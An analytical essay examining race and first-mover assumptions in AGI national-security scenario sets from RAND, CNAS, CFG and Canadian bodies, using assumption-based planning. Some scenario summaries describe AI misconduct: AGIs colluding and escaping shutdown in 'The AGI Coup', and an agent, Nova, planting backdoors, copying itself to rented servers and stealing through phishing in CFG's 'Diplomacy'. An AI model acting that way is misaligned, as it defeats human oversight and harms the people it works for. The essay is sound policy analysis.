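# Race and first-mover assumptions in national-security scenarios of AGI

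## What AGI scenario sets are and what it means to treat AGI as a prize

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can do. Governments want to know how it would affect the balance of power between states, but nobody can predict this with much confidence. Think tanks and some governments therefore write scenario sets, which are groups of imagined futures published together so that planners can prepare for more than one. In a national-security set, the futures differ mainly in who builds AGI, how many others have it, whether anyone controls it, and which countries end up stronger.

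Many AGI scenario sets treat AGI as a prize: one state reaches it first and gains a lasting advantage. That may be true, but it depends on several claims about the world. These claims are often written into a scenario's plot without any argument for them, which makes them easy to overlook.

### Who writes the sets, and for whom

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has long worked for the US military, has a *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* that runs research, games and meetings for decision-makers in government and the private sector. The RAND scenario set discussed most below comes from *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), which describes eight possible futures written for US policymakers. Pavel, Ke and colleagues read the literature, drafted the scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers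 and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They acknowledge that most of the interviewees were AI experts, so any blind spots those experts share may have carried over into the scenarios.

Canada has two sets. In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, a central department of the federal government, gathered about 30 people in Ottawa for a day: security and intelligence officials, AI researchers, and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote up the result in *AI National Security Scenarios*. The other set, *Foresight on AI* (2026), has four scenarios and comes from Policy Horizons Canada, a foresight body within the government. In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations produced *Advanced AI possible futures*, also for policymakers.

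### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes what might follow if something happened, without estimating how likely that is. A forecast does make that estimate, and events can prove it wrong. Policy Horizons Canada offers its scenarios "not as predictions", and Pavel and colleagues give the same warning about theirs. They deliberately chose the futures with the largest effects over the most probable ones. Cass-Beggs and da Mota defend that choice by arguing that even if the chance of AGI or something stronger within five years were only five percent, the stakes are so high that a government without a plan would be irresponsible.

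*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) makes an older argument for working this way. It points out that Cold War planners could reasonably extend current trends into one most likely world and plan for that. After the Soviet Union collapsed, no single future was very likely, and a plan based on one risked being badly wrong.

Even when authors say that none of their scenarios is a prediction, they still tell planners what is worth preparing for, because they can write only a handful and must choose which futures to include. If the same thing happens in every scenario, readers will tend to take it as given, even if the disclaimer is firm.

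### AGI, superintelligence and the size of the lead

Definitions of AGI vary in how much they require. Pavel and colleagues mean AI "capable of performing any intellectual task that humans can perform". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) is stricter, requiring systems at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and able to act on their own over long periods. RAND Europe (2025) requires only that AI match humans at most economically useful cognitive work. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses a still looser definition, human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A state might meet the loosest of these definitions years before it met the strictest, so "the first to reach AGI" could refer to different states at different dates.

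The choice of definition also affects advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI.

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans in nearly every field. Cass-Beggs and da Mota focus their scenarios on superintelligence rather than AGI because they expect AGI to lead to it quickly. They reason that whoever has one human-level system can run many copies of it at high speed, and the copies can work on better AI. If they are wrong, a state could have AGI for years without superintelligence following.

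First-mover advantage is whatever a state gains from reaching AGI before its rivals. The term covers both gains that last six months and gains that are permanent. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) provides a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from leads that reinforce themselves.

The most extreme form of the prize is a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as a "level of technological and other advantages" that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination". Bostrom was writing about AI projects, and he thought one project's chance of getting that far ahead depended a good deal on how fast AI improved. If AI went from human-level to vastly superhuman in days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly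 finish before a second had begun the transition, but if it took decades, several could make the transition at the same time. Security writers have since applied the term to states, though a state would hold the advantage only if it controlled the project.

Not everyone who argues for racing uses Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority", which Mateusz treats as the same thing. But the two seem to differ, because a state can be far stronger than its opponent and still fail to impose its will, as Mateusz's own examples of the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq show.

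### The five claims inside the race assumption

The race assumption consists of five claims taken together:

1. Threshold: AGI is a recognisable line, so that one can tell who has crossed it and when.
2. Lasting advantage: the first state across gains a large lead and keeps it.
3. Control: that state can make what it has built do what it wants.
4. A racing rival: another state is trying to get there first.
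5. No available restraint: the rivals cannot agree to hold back, or could not trust each other to keep the agreement.

Other writers divide the assumptions differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or will. The second assumption includes control of AGI, which should be listed separately because a state could build AGI first and lose control of it. Mateusz separates four questions: whether such a technology is possible, whether American dominance would be good, whether the United States could build the technology soon enough, and whether racing would still be its best option once rivals had reacted. Mateusz complains that most people argue about the last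 question and leave the rest in the background.

The threshold claim gets the least attention, though the idea of a race depends on it. A race needs a finish line, which is why, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark in a footnote, there is no GDP race. CNAS allows that the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case governments could disagree about whether anyone had won.

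The claim that restraint is unavailable usually rests on the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, so both race and end up with 2, though both would prefer 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this dilemma as the racing view in order to attack it. Those who say that restraint is unavailable are claiming that the scores fall in this order and that no treaty, inspection or threat could change them.

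An invented scenario shows how much depends on each claim. Arden and Brise are rival states. In March 2031, a laboratory in Arden completes an AGI, eight months ahead of Brise's project. Arden uses it to work on weapons, cyberattacks and better AI. By the time Brise finishes, the gap is too wide to close, and Brise accepts Arden's terms. Arden's planners read this scenario years before 2031 and conclude that they should speed up their AGI project.

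Now suppose there is no clear threshold. Arden's systems improve every month but remain uneven, and its own ministers cannot agree on whether they have AGI. Brise hears a rumour that they do and must decide whether to attack. Suppose instead that the threshold is clear but the advantage of crossing it first fades. Brise crosses it in November, having copied much of what Arden did, and Arden has had one good year. That year might still have been worth hurrying for, but it would not have justified every sacrifice. If instead control fails, Arden's system starts to pursue something nobody in Arden intended, and finishing first only means that Arden has the accident first.

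If Brise is not racing, it has spent the decade putting ordinary AI into factories and hospitals, and Arden, with no rival to beat, could have taken two more years over testing. If restraint was possible, the two governments agreed in 2029 to cap the size of their largest AI systems and to let inspectors into each other's data centres, and March 2031 passes without incident.

The advice to run faster follows easily only from the original story. But dropping a claim doesn't always make the world safer. The version without a threshold may well be the most dangerous, because Brise could start a war over a rumour.

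### What a set fixes, varies and concludes

Authors can handle any of the five claims in three ways. They can fix it as true in every future, vary it so that readers can compare a future where it holds with one where it fails, or conclude it from other premises.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five paths for AI capability with two levels of controllability and three numbers of leading actors, which makes 30 possible futures, and they develop five. Some of the five contain a superintelligence that people can control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think such control is "highly unlikely", at least if superintelligence comes soon, but they included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. The Centre for Future Generations varies whether AGI arrives at all. In its "Plateau" future, AI hits technical limits and nobody reaches AGI. CNAS, in an analysis rather than a scenario set,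 assumes that AGI exists or is imminent. It concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", and it argues for this openly, so readers can dispute the reasoning.

A scenario set becomes misleading when its writers present an assumption or a design choice as a finding. Pavel and colleagues assume throughout that AGI is possible and transformative, and vary how many actors build it and who gains power. They say their scenarios demonstrate that centralisation is "a crucial determinant" of the outcome. But they chose centralisation as an axis because their interviewees kept bringing it up, and then wrote the outcomes themselves, so the scenarios can illustrate the interviewees' opinion but not confirm it. They are more candid about a future in which American technical leadership pays off, adding that this is unclear and that a fast follower (a state that builds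 AGI second but still gets most of the benefits) might do just as well.

### A standard for judging the sets

RAND has its own method for this kind of problem, assumption-based planning, which Pavel and colleagues name as an inspiration. RAND researchers developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. As Dewar and colleagues describe it, planners begin by listing the plan's assumptions. An assumption is important if its failure would require significant changes to the plan. Next, planners look for events that could plausibly happen within the planning period and would make such an assumption fail. Then they define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption growing weaker or stronger. Finally, they define shaping actions, to make an assumption hold or fail, and hedging actions, to prepare for its failure.

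Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the method using a plan for a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes dry weather, and a forecast of rain is a signpost. It also assumes a free table, and the host can shape that assumption by booking one. If the car has been acting up, asking today to borrow a neighbour's is a hedge. Dewar calls the most important assumptions "load-bearing" and builds scenarios by imagining worlds in which one has failed.

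In one of Dewar's real cases, analysts noticed in 1987 that a proposed military doctrine assumed the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The assumption was reasonable, and it later became safer. But it could have failed, so the planners changed the doctrine to address the lead explicitly.

The method gives three tests for an AGI scenario set. The set should state which of the five claims it relies on, each claim that could plausibly fail should fail in at least one of its futures, and it should name signposts. A signpost for a racing rival might be a state order that reserves money and chips for a single AGI programme. A signpost for a lasting advantage might be the number of months a second laboratory needs to match the first. Dewar and colleagues warn that a good signpost must be unambiguous and hard to fake. Such signposts are hard to find when a rival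 has every reason to hide what it is doing.

Dewar and colleagues designed the standard to improve existing plans, but scenario authors often write before there is a plan. Dewar and colleagues also admit that no one can prove in the short term that a planning method works. A set that fails all three tests could still describe the future correctly, but if it didn't, its readers would have no way of noticing in time.

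### Positions on the race assumption

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, accepts most of the race assumption. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his Situational Awareness, argues that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that China is still in the running. CNAS doubts the prize, since a state might fail to turn AGI into wealth and power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is against everyone's interest, including the winner's, and therefore self-defeating. Mateusz adds that belief in a race may be self-fulfilling, because an American crash programme could provoke the Chinese one it was supposed to answer. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting prize as itself a danger, and proposes making the United States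 more resilient in response. These positions do not correspond neatly to a preference for faster or slower development. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned together with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

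## How the main scenario sets build in a race

RAND has published two sets of scenarios about AI and the power of nations, and the race is far more prominent in the second. The first set, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), sorts four futures by who controls AI. In one, American companies lead and the government buys what they invent. In another, fear of a catastrophe pushes the US government to take over AI development, perhaps with allies. In a third, Huawei, Baidu and a Beijing research academy announce a breakthrough that Western policymakers failed to see coming. In the fourth, governments, companies and universities around the world pool money and computing power in a consortium that also checks that AI systems are reliable.

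An arms race is mentioned by name only in the government takeover scenario, where the takeover leads other governments to start programmes of their own "for fear that they will be left behind". The Chinese breakthrough also causes alarm, this time in Washington, but the consensus among the experts RAND consulted was that China was "highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI", though it might do better than the United States at putting existing AI to work. A leader would struggle to keep others out if, as Pavel and colleagues thought in 2023, AI is hard to contain because data and computing power are widely available and nobody can predict where the next advance will come from.

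By July 2025, when RAND published its set of eight futures, the starting point had changed because experts now generally agreed that the United States led, and nearly all ranked China second. Export controls on advanced chips, which work only if computing power is scarce, had become one of the main ways for Washington to shape the outcome. RAND now sorted its futures partly by the race, which had earlier been a side effect in one story.

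### How RAND sorted its eight futures

Pavel and colleagues started with academic papers, found the subject "highly undertheorized", and added statements from the AI industry, journalists and technologists. This brought the industry's expectations into the work early. For instance, the introduction to the scenarios mentions talk among AI professionals of an impending "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up innovation across many fields at once.

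In 26 interviews of about an hour each, experts reacted to draft futures that differed mainly in whether anyone had managed to govern AGI. The sorting by which country gained power came later. The interviewers asked which draft was most likely, which was best, what was missing, and what would follow if companies or the US government took charge. Their published questions don't cover whether China was racing to AGI or how long a lead would last, so experts with doubts about either had to raise them unprompted.

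The final set has two axes. The first is centralisation, or how many actors build AGI. If building it stays very expensive, or governments restrict the chips, only a few can. A discovery that made it cheap would let in many more, and so would an owner who put a finished model online. The second axis is the effect on the power of states. Crossing the two gives this grid:

| | AGI empowers the United States | AGI empowers US adversaries | AGI disempowers both | AGI development is halted |
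|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiple actors "tightly race"** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the text, Pavel and colleagues define decentralised development by the number of builders, but the label on the grid's upper row describes a tight race. Several countries can build something without racing, as they do with railways. The lower row describes a contest in which one side has pulled ahead. Neither row fits a world in which nobody is in a hurry, or one in which one state pursues AGI while its rivals spend their money elsewhere.

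The columns have a similar effect. The first two record whose power rises relative to the other side's, so a future in which AGI makes everyone richer without changing the balance of power has no obvious place. The interviewees were "generally averse" to describing the outcome as the United States winning or losing, and expected a large transformation with very mixed effects. Pavel and colleagues added the third and fourth columns in response, but the first two still describe a win and a loss.

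They also considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain on the rest of the world. They merged it into the first two columns because, they say, such gains often favour one side. That may well be true, but it removes the only column in which both rivals could have come out ahead. Readers would want to see that column when judging whether the race is worth running.

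### Futures with several builders

In the Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. AGI helps defenders about as much as attackers, so it does not upset the military balance. American firms, universities and defence organisations adopt it quickly. The United States and its allies also keep chips and data from their adversaries, who fall behind even though they have made AGI breakthroughs of their own.

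Reaching AGI first matters little in this scenario, which never establishes who was first. The American advantage comes from wide use at home and scarce chips abroad. The possibility of a successful fast follower is therefore very important, though Pavel and colleagues add that a follower without enough computing power might never catch up. If so, the good outcome depends on chip controls, which the United States cannot enforce alone because other countries hold key parts of the supply chain. It also depends on AGI earning money, since private firms pay for most of the work, and on AGI doing what people want.

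Cold War 2 is closer to the usual picture of an AI race. The United States and China each develop AGI as fast as they can and try to deny each other the means to do so. Both believe AGI could put one of them ahead, and neither "feels it can allow its rival to gain a competitive advantage from AGI", but they end up with roughly equivalent systems. Meanwhile, drones, submarines and cyberweapons raise the chance of an accidental clash near Taiwan or in the South China Sea, and the two governments can hardly talk about safety.

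RAND puts this future in the column where AGI empowers America's adversaries. The United States and China are level, but RAND counts parity as a Chinese gain because the United States has lost its clear edge. That may be a fair classification for an adviser in Washington, but it means that anything less than an American lead appears in the grid as a loss. A planner in Beijing or Brussels would have drawn the grid differently.

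The Wild Frontier has no winner. AGI turns out to be cheap, or thieves steal the models, or their owners publish them, and governments fail to control the chips. Soon states, corporations, criminals and political radicals all have AGI, some of them deploy it recklessly, and governments lose power to nonstate groups. Pavel and colleagues compare this to cyberattacks, which many groups can already carry out, and to American fears in the 1960s that nuclear weapons would spread to many countries. The first state to build AGI gains very little from being first. The competition continues with more competitors and gives all of them a reason to put performance ahead of safety.

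### Futures with one leader

The New '90s comes closest to the full race assumption. American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government. AI proves much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control and decides not to spread the technology widely. Foreign rivals build AGI more than a year later and are years behind in using it. The United States, "as the first mover", gains economic growth, military strength and the power to decide who else benefits.

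The scenario depends on the gap between the United States and its rivals, which Pavel and colleagues hardly explain. They write that it "could be for any number of reasons", such as export controls, better protection against theft, or rivals failing to find a way of building AGI with fewer chips. Any of these could stop holding independently of the others, so a planner would want to know which one was sustaining the lead. The scenario also doesn't show that the lead lasts, because it has no dates and ends while the United States is still ahead. Pavel and colleagues concede that historical analogies are weaker here, and offer American supremacy in the 1990s and Britain's head start in the Industrial Revolution. Britain lost its lead, and the American lead had narrowed by 2025.

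In Authoritarian Advantage, China comes out ahead because it leads in spreading AGI through its economy and society, again not because it reaches AGI first. It sells surveillance systems abroad, replaces low-skilled workers with machines, and uses AGI to repress dissidents with great accuracy. The United States suffers disinformation, unemployment and unrest, and hurts itself further with protectionist policies. The scenario would work almost as well if an American company had built the first AGI, because the outcome depends on how well each political system copes with it.

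This scenario assumes, almost in passing, that AGI can be controlled. An autocrat's subordinates often hide bad news, and Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI would solve this problem by being "inherently loyal and presumably truthful". Elsewhere in the set, they treat whether anyone can build such an AGI as an open question.

The AGI Coup assumes the reverse. Companies hurry to build and deploy AGI, use it to speed up AI research, and end up with systems that far surpass people. Armed forces also come to rely on these systems. Anyone more careful falls behind. Because the work was rushed, the safeguards are weak, and the AGIs begin to coordinate with one another and pursue their own goals. By the time people notice, society depends on the systems too heavily to switch them off.

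For this takeover to happen, AGIs must be able to acquire goals that harm people, human oversight and technical safeguards must fail to stop them, and the AGIs must be able to collude and together overcome governments. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that such collusion goes beyond anything existing research has shown. They also describe a takeover without collusion, in which people gradually hand authority to AGI because it is more efficient.

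The AGI Coup is the strongest warning against racing among the seven, since haste causes the loss of control. But it also contains the usual argument for racing, because those who are cautious fall behind. A reader could conclude that everyone should slow down, or that the most careful country should get far enough ahead to be careful without being overtaken. The story does not show which is possible.

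### Mushroom Cloud Computing

In the eighth future, a crisis comes before anyone has AGI. China's leaders see the United States pulling ahead in AI and fear that the lead will become permanent. Changes in the structure of American forces and American pressure on China's supply of advanced chips add to their worry. They fear economic strangulation and a weakening grip on their own country, and conclude that they must do something drastic while they can. Pavel and colleagues suggest that they might try much harder to control Taiwan, the source of the most advanced chips, including by threatening military action.

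The crisis starts from a belief that AGI would give a lasting advantage. Nobody in the story has shown that it would, and American AI has not defeated anybody. Pavel and colleagues write that perceptions of AGI's strategic value, "rather than its actual capabilities, could drive conflict dynamics".

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose China's leaders value waiting at 10 if the American lead is temporary and 2 if it is permanent, and value acting now at 4, with all the dangers included. If they put the probability of a permanent lead at *p*, waiting is worth 10 − 8*p*, so they prefer to act once *p* is above 75 percent. Now suppose chip controls make even a temporary lead painful, so that waiting through one is worth only 6. The value of waiting falls to 6 − 4*p*, and they prefer to act once *p* is above 50 percent. The true duration of the American lead does not affect this calculation,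 so a government that talks constantly about winning permanent dominance could raise its rival's *p* without gaining any advantage.

Some of the historical precedents fit the scenario better than others. The closest is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when Japanese leaders under economic sanctions preferred a war to gradual decline. Pavel and colleagues cite the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facilities to show that states take large risks to stop others from acquiring powerful technologies. In those two cases, though, the stronger state attacked, whereas China is falling behind in this scenario. Pavel and colleagues could have made more of Iraq as support for the point about perception, because the invaders never found the weapons stockpiles they had gone to war over.

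Pavel and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Unlike Japan in 1941, China has nuclear weapons and close economic ties to the countries it would confront. In the invented example, if a war between nuclear powers is worth less than 2, acting is never worthwhile, however pessimistic China's leaders become. Pavel and colleagues think these restraints might still fail if the leaders saw AGI as decisive for national power. In the example, that would mean rating permanent inferiority far below 2.

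They add a further condition, that seizing or blocking key parts of the AI supply chain must be enough to stop a rival's programme. If it isn't, China would gain little by acting, and AGI would probably spread to many countries instead. The story also fits its column poorly. RAND defines a halt as having "no impact on geopolitics", but the story involves a confrontation over Taiwan and ends before anything has halted.

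*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, distinguishes the temptation to go to war to secure AGI's advantages from the temptation to go to war to deny them to a rival. A move on Taiwan could serve both purposes. Frelinger and Mueller argue that the United States should put avoiding a strategic disaster of this kind ahead of winning the race.

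### Which claims the stories keep

The next table shows which of the race assumption's five claims hold in each of the seven stories. "Kept" means the claim holds, "dropped" means it fails, and "not raised" means it doesn't come up. Some of these ratings are judgement calls, especially those for Authoritarian Advantage.

| Story | Threshold | Lasting advantage | Control | Racing rival | No available restraint |
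|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of Democracies | Kept | Kept, through wide use and chip controls | Kept | Kept | Not raised |
| Cold War 2 | Kept | Dropped, though both sides believe in it | In doubt | Kept | Kept |
| The Wild Frontier | Kept, with many crossing | Dropped | Fails in places | Kept, with many rivals | Kept |
| The New '90s | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, but far behind | Not raised |
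| Authoritarian Advantage | Kept | Kept, through political system | Kept | Unclear | Not raised |
| The AGI Coup | Vague | Dropped for states | Dropped | Kept, mainly among companies | Kept |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Not reached | Believed, never tested | Not raised | Kept | Not raised |
| **Across the seven** | **Fixed** | **Varied** | **Varied** | **Fixed** | **Fixed** |

The set covers lasting advantage and control well. Its seven stories include a first mover who gains little and an AGI that nobody can control. The Corked Bottle is the only exception on restraint in the full set of eight.

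The other two claims get no such test. Pavel and colleagues say in a footnote that defining AGI is not their concern, yet they tell policymakers to prepare for "a moment of AGI takeoff". The seven stories never show governments arguing over whether that moment has come. China or some other rival is a serious competitor in every story, and none is about a China that has decided AGI is not worth the money. The experts' view that China was second in AI development does not show that China is trying to reach AGI first, because a country can be second in a technology without having that goal.

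*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay reposted by the Turkish website Kritik Bakis, builds eight worlds from three binary questions: whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or plans to imitate later. In half of these worlds China is not racing, and in half a latecomer can catch up easily. Only one world combines superintelligence, breakthroughs that are hard to copy, and a racing China. The count doesn't measure how probable that world is, but it shows how many conditions it depends on.

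RAND's set also lists no signposts, although Pavel and colleagues discuss the assumptions behind each story at length and say they looked for some signposts. A signpost for The New '90s could be a Chinese laboratory matching an American model with far fewer chips.

The gaps matter more when the paper turns to advice. It promises no specific recommendations, but its conclusion calls investment in American AI leadership "a foundational strategy across multiple favorable scenarios". The two favourable scenarios assume that American leadership pays off, so they are not evidence for the advice. Readers who already believe in a first-mover advantage may go further. Predd and colleagues report that participants in RAND exercises called for a more aggressive response when they expected such an advantage.

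### CNAS's four phases

In an August 2026 report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, describes four successive phases and asks what choices Washington and Beijing would face in each. In the first phase, both states are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is on the cusp of it. In the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do.

Some of RAND's scenarios fit into this sequence. Mushroom Cloud Computing belongs around the second phase, when one side fears what the other is about to gain. The New '90s describes the third phase but not how it ends, and Cold War 2 describes the fourth. First-mover advantage therefore depends partly on how long the third phase lasts. CNAS does not specify that length or assume that a state with AGI could turn it into power. An eight-month third phase might allow a few espionage successes and some new weapons,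 while a ten-year one could reorder the world economy.

Either country can be the leader or the laggard in these phases. China is the desperate laggard in RAND's scenario, but the CNAS analysis also considers a United States that falls behind, and several of its recommendations prepare for that case. CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to copy or steal the technology if China has it first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on how a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or by a cyberattack that might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The options also include military strikes on Chinese data centres.

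CNAS supposes AGI only for the sake of the analysis and makes no judgement about whether it will come, so Wilkins overstates the premise in describing it as a belief that AGI is inevitable. The strike options show how dangerous the second and third phases are, whichever country is behind. If the United States would consider bombing data centres to avoid coming second, it has little reason to expect China to be more patient.

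CNAS handles the threshold better than RAND. It accepts that an unclear threshold would make the phases unclear, and it recommends that the government track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. Those measurements could serve as signposts.

The first phase is the weak point because it has both states already pursuing AGI. The same report finds that AGI is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and that it might never be. A sequence based on that finding could begin with only the United States pursuing AGI. American planners would then have to consider whether their own programme would bring China into the race, a question the four phases don't address.

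## How the scenario sets portray cooperation and mutual restraint

The Corked Bottle is the only one of RAND's eight futures in which rival states agree to hold back. It starts when an AI system malfunctions on a large scale, for example by damaging critical infrastructure. Governments fear that AGI could cause more accidents and perhaps unsettle relations between states, so they negotiate a treaty, which the United States and China both sign. The treaty requires countries to restrict AGI development and let international monitors check their data centres.

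In Pavel and colleagues' scenario, the two governments cheat on their treaty by continuing to fund AGI work, because the advantage it might bring is too large to give up. The treaty still slows the work considerably, and both governments sincerely fear accidents. Their armed forces explore uses for AGI but struggle to find adequate ways to test whether it is safe and reliable.

Verification is patchy, so each side watches for indirect signs of cheating by the other, such as scientific breakthroughs or sudden changes in economic growth and infrastructure. These signs would be hard to interpret, because a country might grow faster by making good use of ordinary, permitted AI, and a careful cheat would keep its discoveries secret. They therefore meet neither of Dewar and colleagues' criteria for signposts, which were that they be unambiguous and hard to fake.

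The story ends with each power still deciding whether to break the treaty openly and pursue military dominance, use systems just short of AGI in peacetime military operations, or do something else. Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma that is stable for now but always "on the verge of tipping into mutual destruction".

The Corked Bottle, the one agreed halt in RAND's scenarios, is unstable and hardly a halt. Pavel and colleagues describe the halted futures as ones in which the risk seems so great that "no actor pursues the technology to maturity", but in this scenario the two leading actors are still pursuing it.

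The treaty still keeps AGI away from criminals and other nonstate groups, which prevents the chaos of The Wild Frontier. This works partly because AGI remains expensive or difficult to build, so there are only a few developers to watch. The treaty also slows development, and even with both sides cheating, a few more years could help a great deal if the accident was a warning of something like The AGI Coup.

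Pavel and colleagues draw historical parallels with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of the 1980s. They present the second as an example of the superpowers signing treaties while still developing weapons. But under that treaty the two sides also destroyed an entire class of missiles and inspected each other's sites, so it could just as well have been the model for a scenario in which restraint worked.

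### The futures RAND showed its interviewees

The drafts that RAND's interviewees discussed presented a more hopeful view of governance. Interviewers introduced them as four outcomes, though the interview protocol lists five, two under "Governance Wins" and three under "Governance Loses".

In the first win, the New Renaissance, AGI development continues under effective controls, and an age of scientific discovery follows. In the second, an earlier version of The Corked Bottle, AGI development stops because the risks seem too great. In the three losing drafts, AGI escapes governance altogether, one country or alliance takes control of it and excludes the others, or nonstate groups use it while states grow weaker.

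All three losing drafts have recognisable counterparts in the final set: The AGI Coup, the two futures in which one country dominates, and The Wild Frontier. The Corked Bottle kept its name, but its clean stop became a treaty that both powers evade. Pavel and colleagues say they used the interviews and a literature review to develop the drafts into the final eight scenarios, but they do not explain why The New Renaissance is not among them.

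It is hard to judge how much the set lost, because The New Renaissance takes up only a few lines in the appendices, which do not specify who controls AGI or whether rival states have agreed on the controls. Parts of it survive in other futures, such as The New '90s, where governance arrangements make AGI safe to use, and Coalition of Democracies, where Europe and the United States regulate it together. But in both, the United States keeps the technology, or the chips needed to build it, from its adversaries. None of the eight futures has AGI going ahead under rules that the United States and China share.

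In the report's conclusion, Pavel and colleagues say the Coalition of Democracies scenario demonstrates that successful governance depends on "trust between major powers" and on institutions that can monitor compliance. That may be true, but the scenario does not demonstrate it, because its two largest powers do not trust each other and the American side prospers partly by restricting China's access to chips.

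The interviewees disagreed about whether relations between states would allow any global governance of AGI. Some favoured bringing AGI development into a single multilateral body, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory. Others doubted that this could succeed and wanted the United States to seek permanent leadership with a group of trusted partners. Experts were also sceptical of international governance frameworks generally, mainly because national interests conflict in complicated ways and the technology moves fast. They thought cooperation was unlikely to work if the United States and China distrusted each other.

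The interviewees broadly agreed that AGI would need governance quite different from that of earlier technologies. Several proposed a partnership between governments and AI developers, which might include participants from rival countries. Others thought a smaller group of American allies would do better.

The final set includes American leadership with trusted partners, most clearly in the Coalition of Democracies, but no CERN for AI, although RAND's 2023 set had included a global consortium. The appendices report themes rather than numbers, so readers can't tell how many experts held each view. Counts of how many experts called each draft the most likely and the most preferable would have shown whether they thought the New Renaissance was desirable but implausible, or had little interest in it.

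### An agreement that holds and one that erodes

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) gives a much more detailed account of rivals holding back. Its scenario set *The future of AI*, which includes the Plateau future, gives each of its five futures two endings.

In the future called Diplomacy, cooperation also follows an accident. Nova, an AI agent made by the fictional company FrontierAI, has planted backdoors in the company's systems while helping engineers improve their security. In late 2027, a user presses Nova to make quick profits by trading cryptocurrency. Nova finds its own backdoors, copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly through phishing and theft from digital wallets, before the company and the US authorities shut the copies down. The damage is small, but the public is shocked. Governments agree to fund joint safety research and start planning a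 global monitoring agency.

Early in 2029, another company announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to release. It asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain level of capability, including those used only inside companies. Both governments refuse to stop internal work because they fear falling behind, but they agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public. They also ban open-source models trained with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, a measure of computing.

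This compromise is easier to check than a full halt, because outsiders can see whether a company has released a model but can't easily see what it is training in its data centres. Both governments know the drawback, which is that the agreement doesn't cover secret military projects.

In the ending called Licensed utopia, researchers learn to detect when a model is being deceptive, and six months later announce a solution to AI systems scheming against their overseers. After a year of international debate, the United States, China, the European Union and dozens of other countries sign a treaty. Companies may develop models up to a set capability threshold, which the members review every year and can raise by a supermajority. To get a licence, a company must use standard safety techniques and accept audits and on-site inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which already inspects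 nuclear facilities, enforces the rules. Licensed companies also pay a 25 percent tax, and the members share the revenue.

The rivals keep this agreement, and in September 2032 they raise the threshold together. But a few licensed firms become very powerful, unemployment rises in some regions, and a country outside the treaty tries to steal a model.

The other ending, Unstable pause, starts from the same agreement of 2029. This time, new models stop reasoning in text that people can read, which makes it harder for researchers to tell what they are doing. The pause also hinders safety work, because companies cannot release their best models and safety researchers outside the United States have no access to the systems they are trying to make safe. Governments discuss building monitoring devices into AI chips, but someone might remove the devices or secretly make chips without them. In July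 2031, FrontierAI's chief executive urges the US president to reconsider, and after weeks of consultation the president allows a year-long "controlled pilot". China does the same within days. Both governments publicly say the pilots build confidence, while their generals treat them as a sprint.

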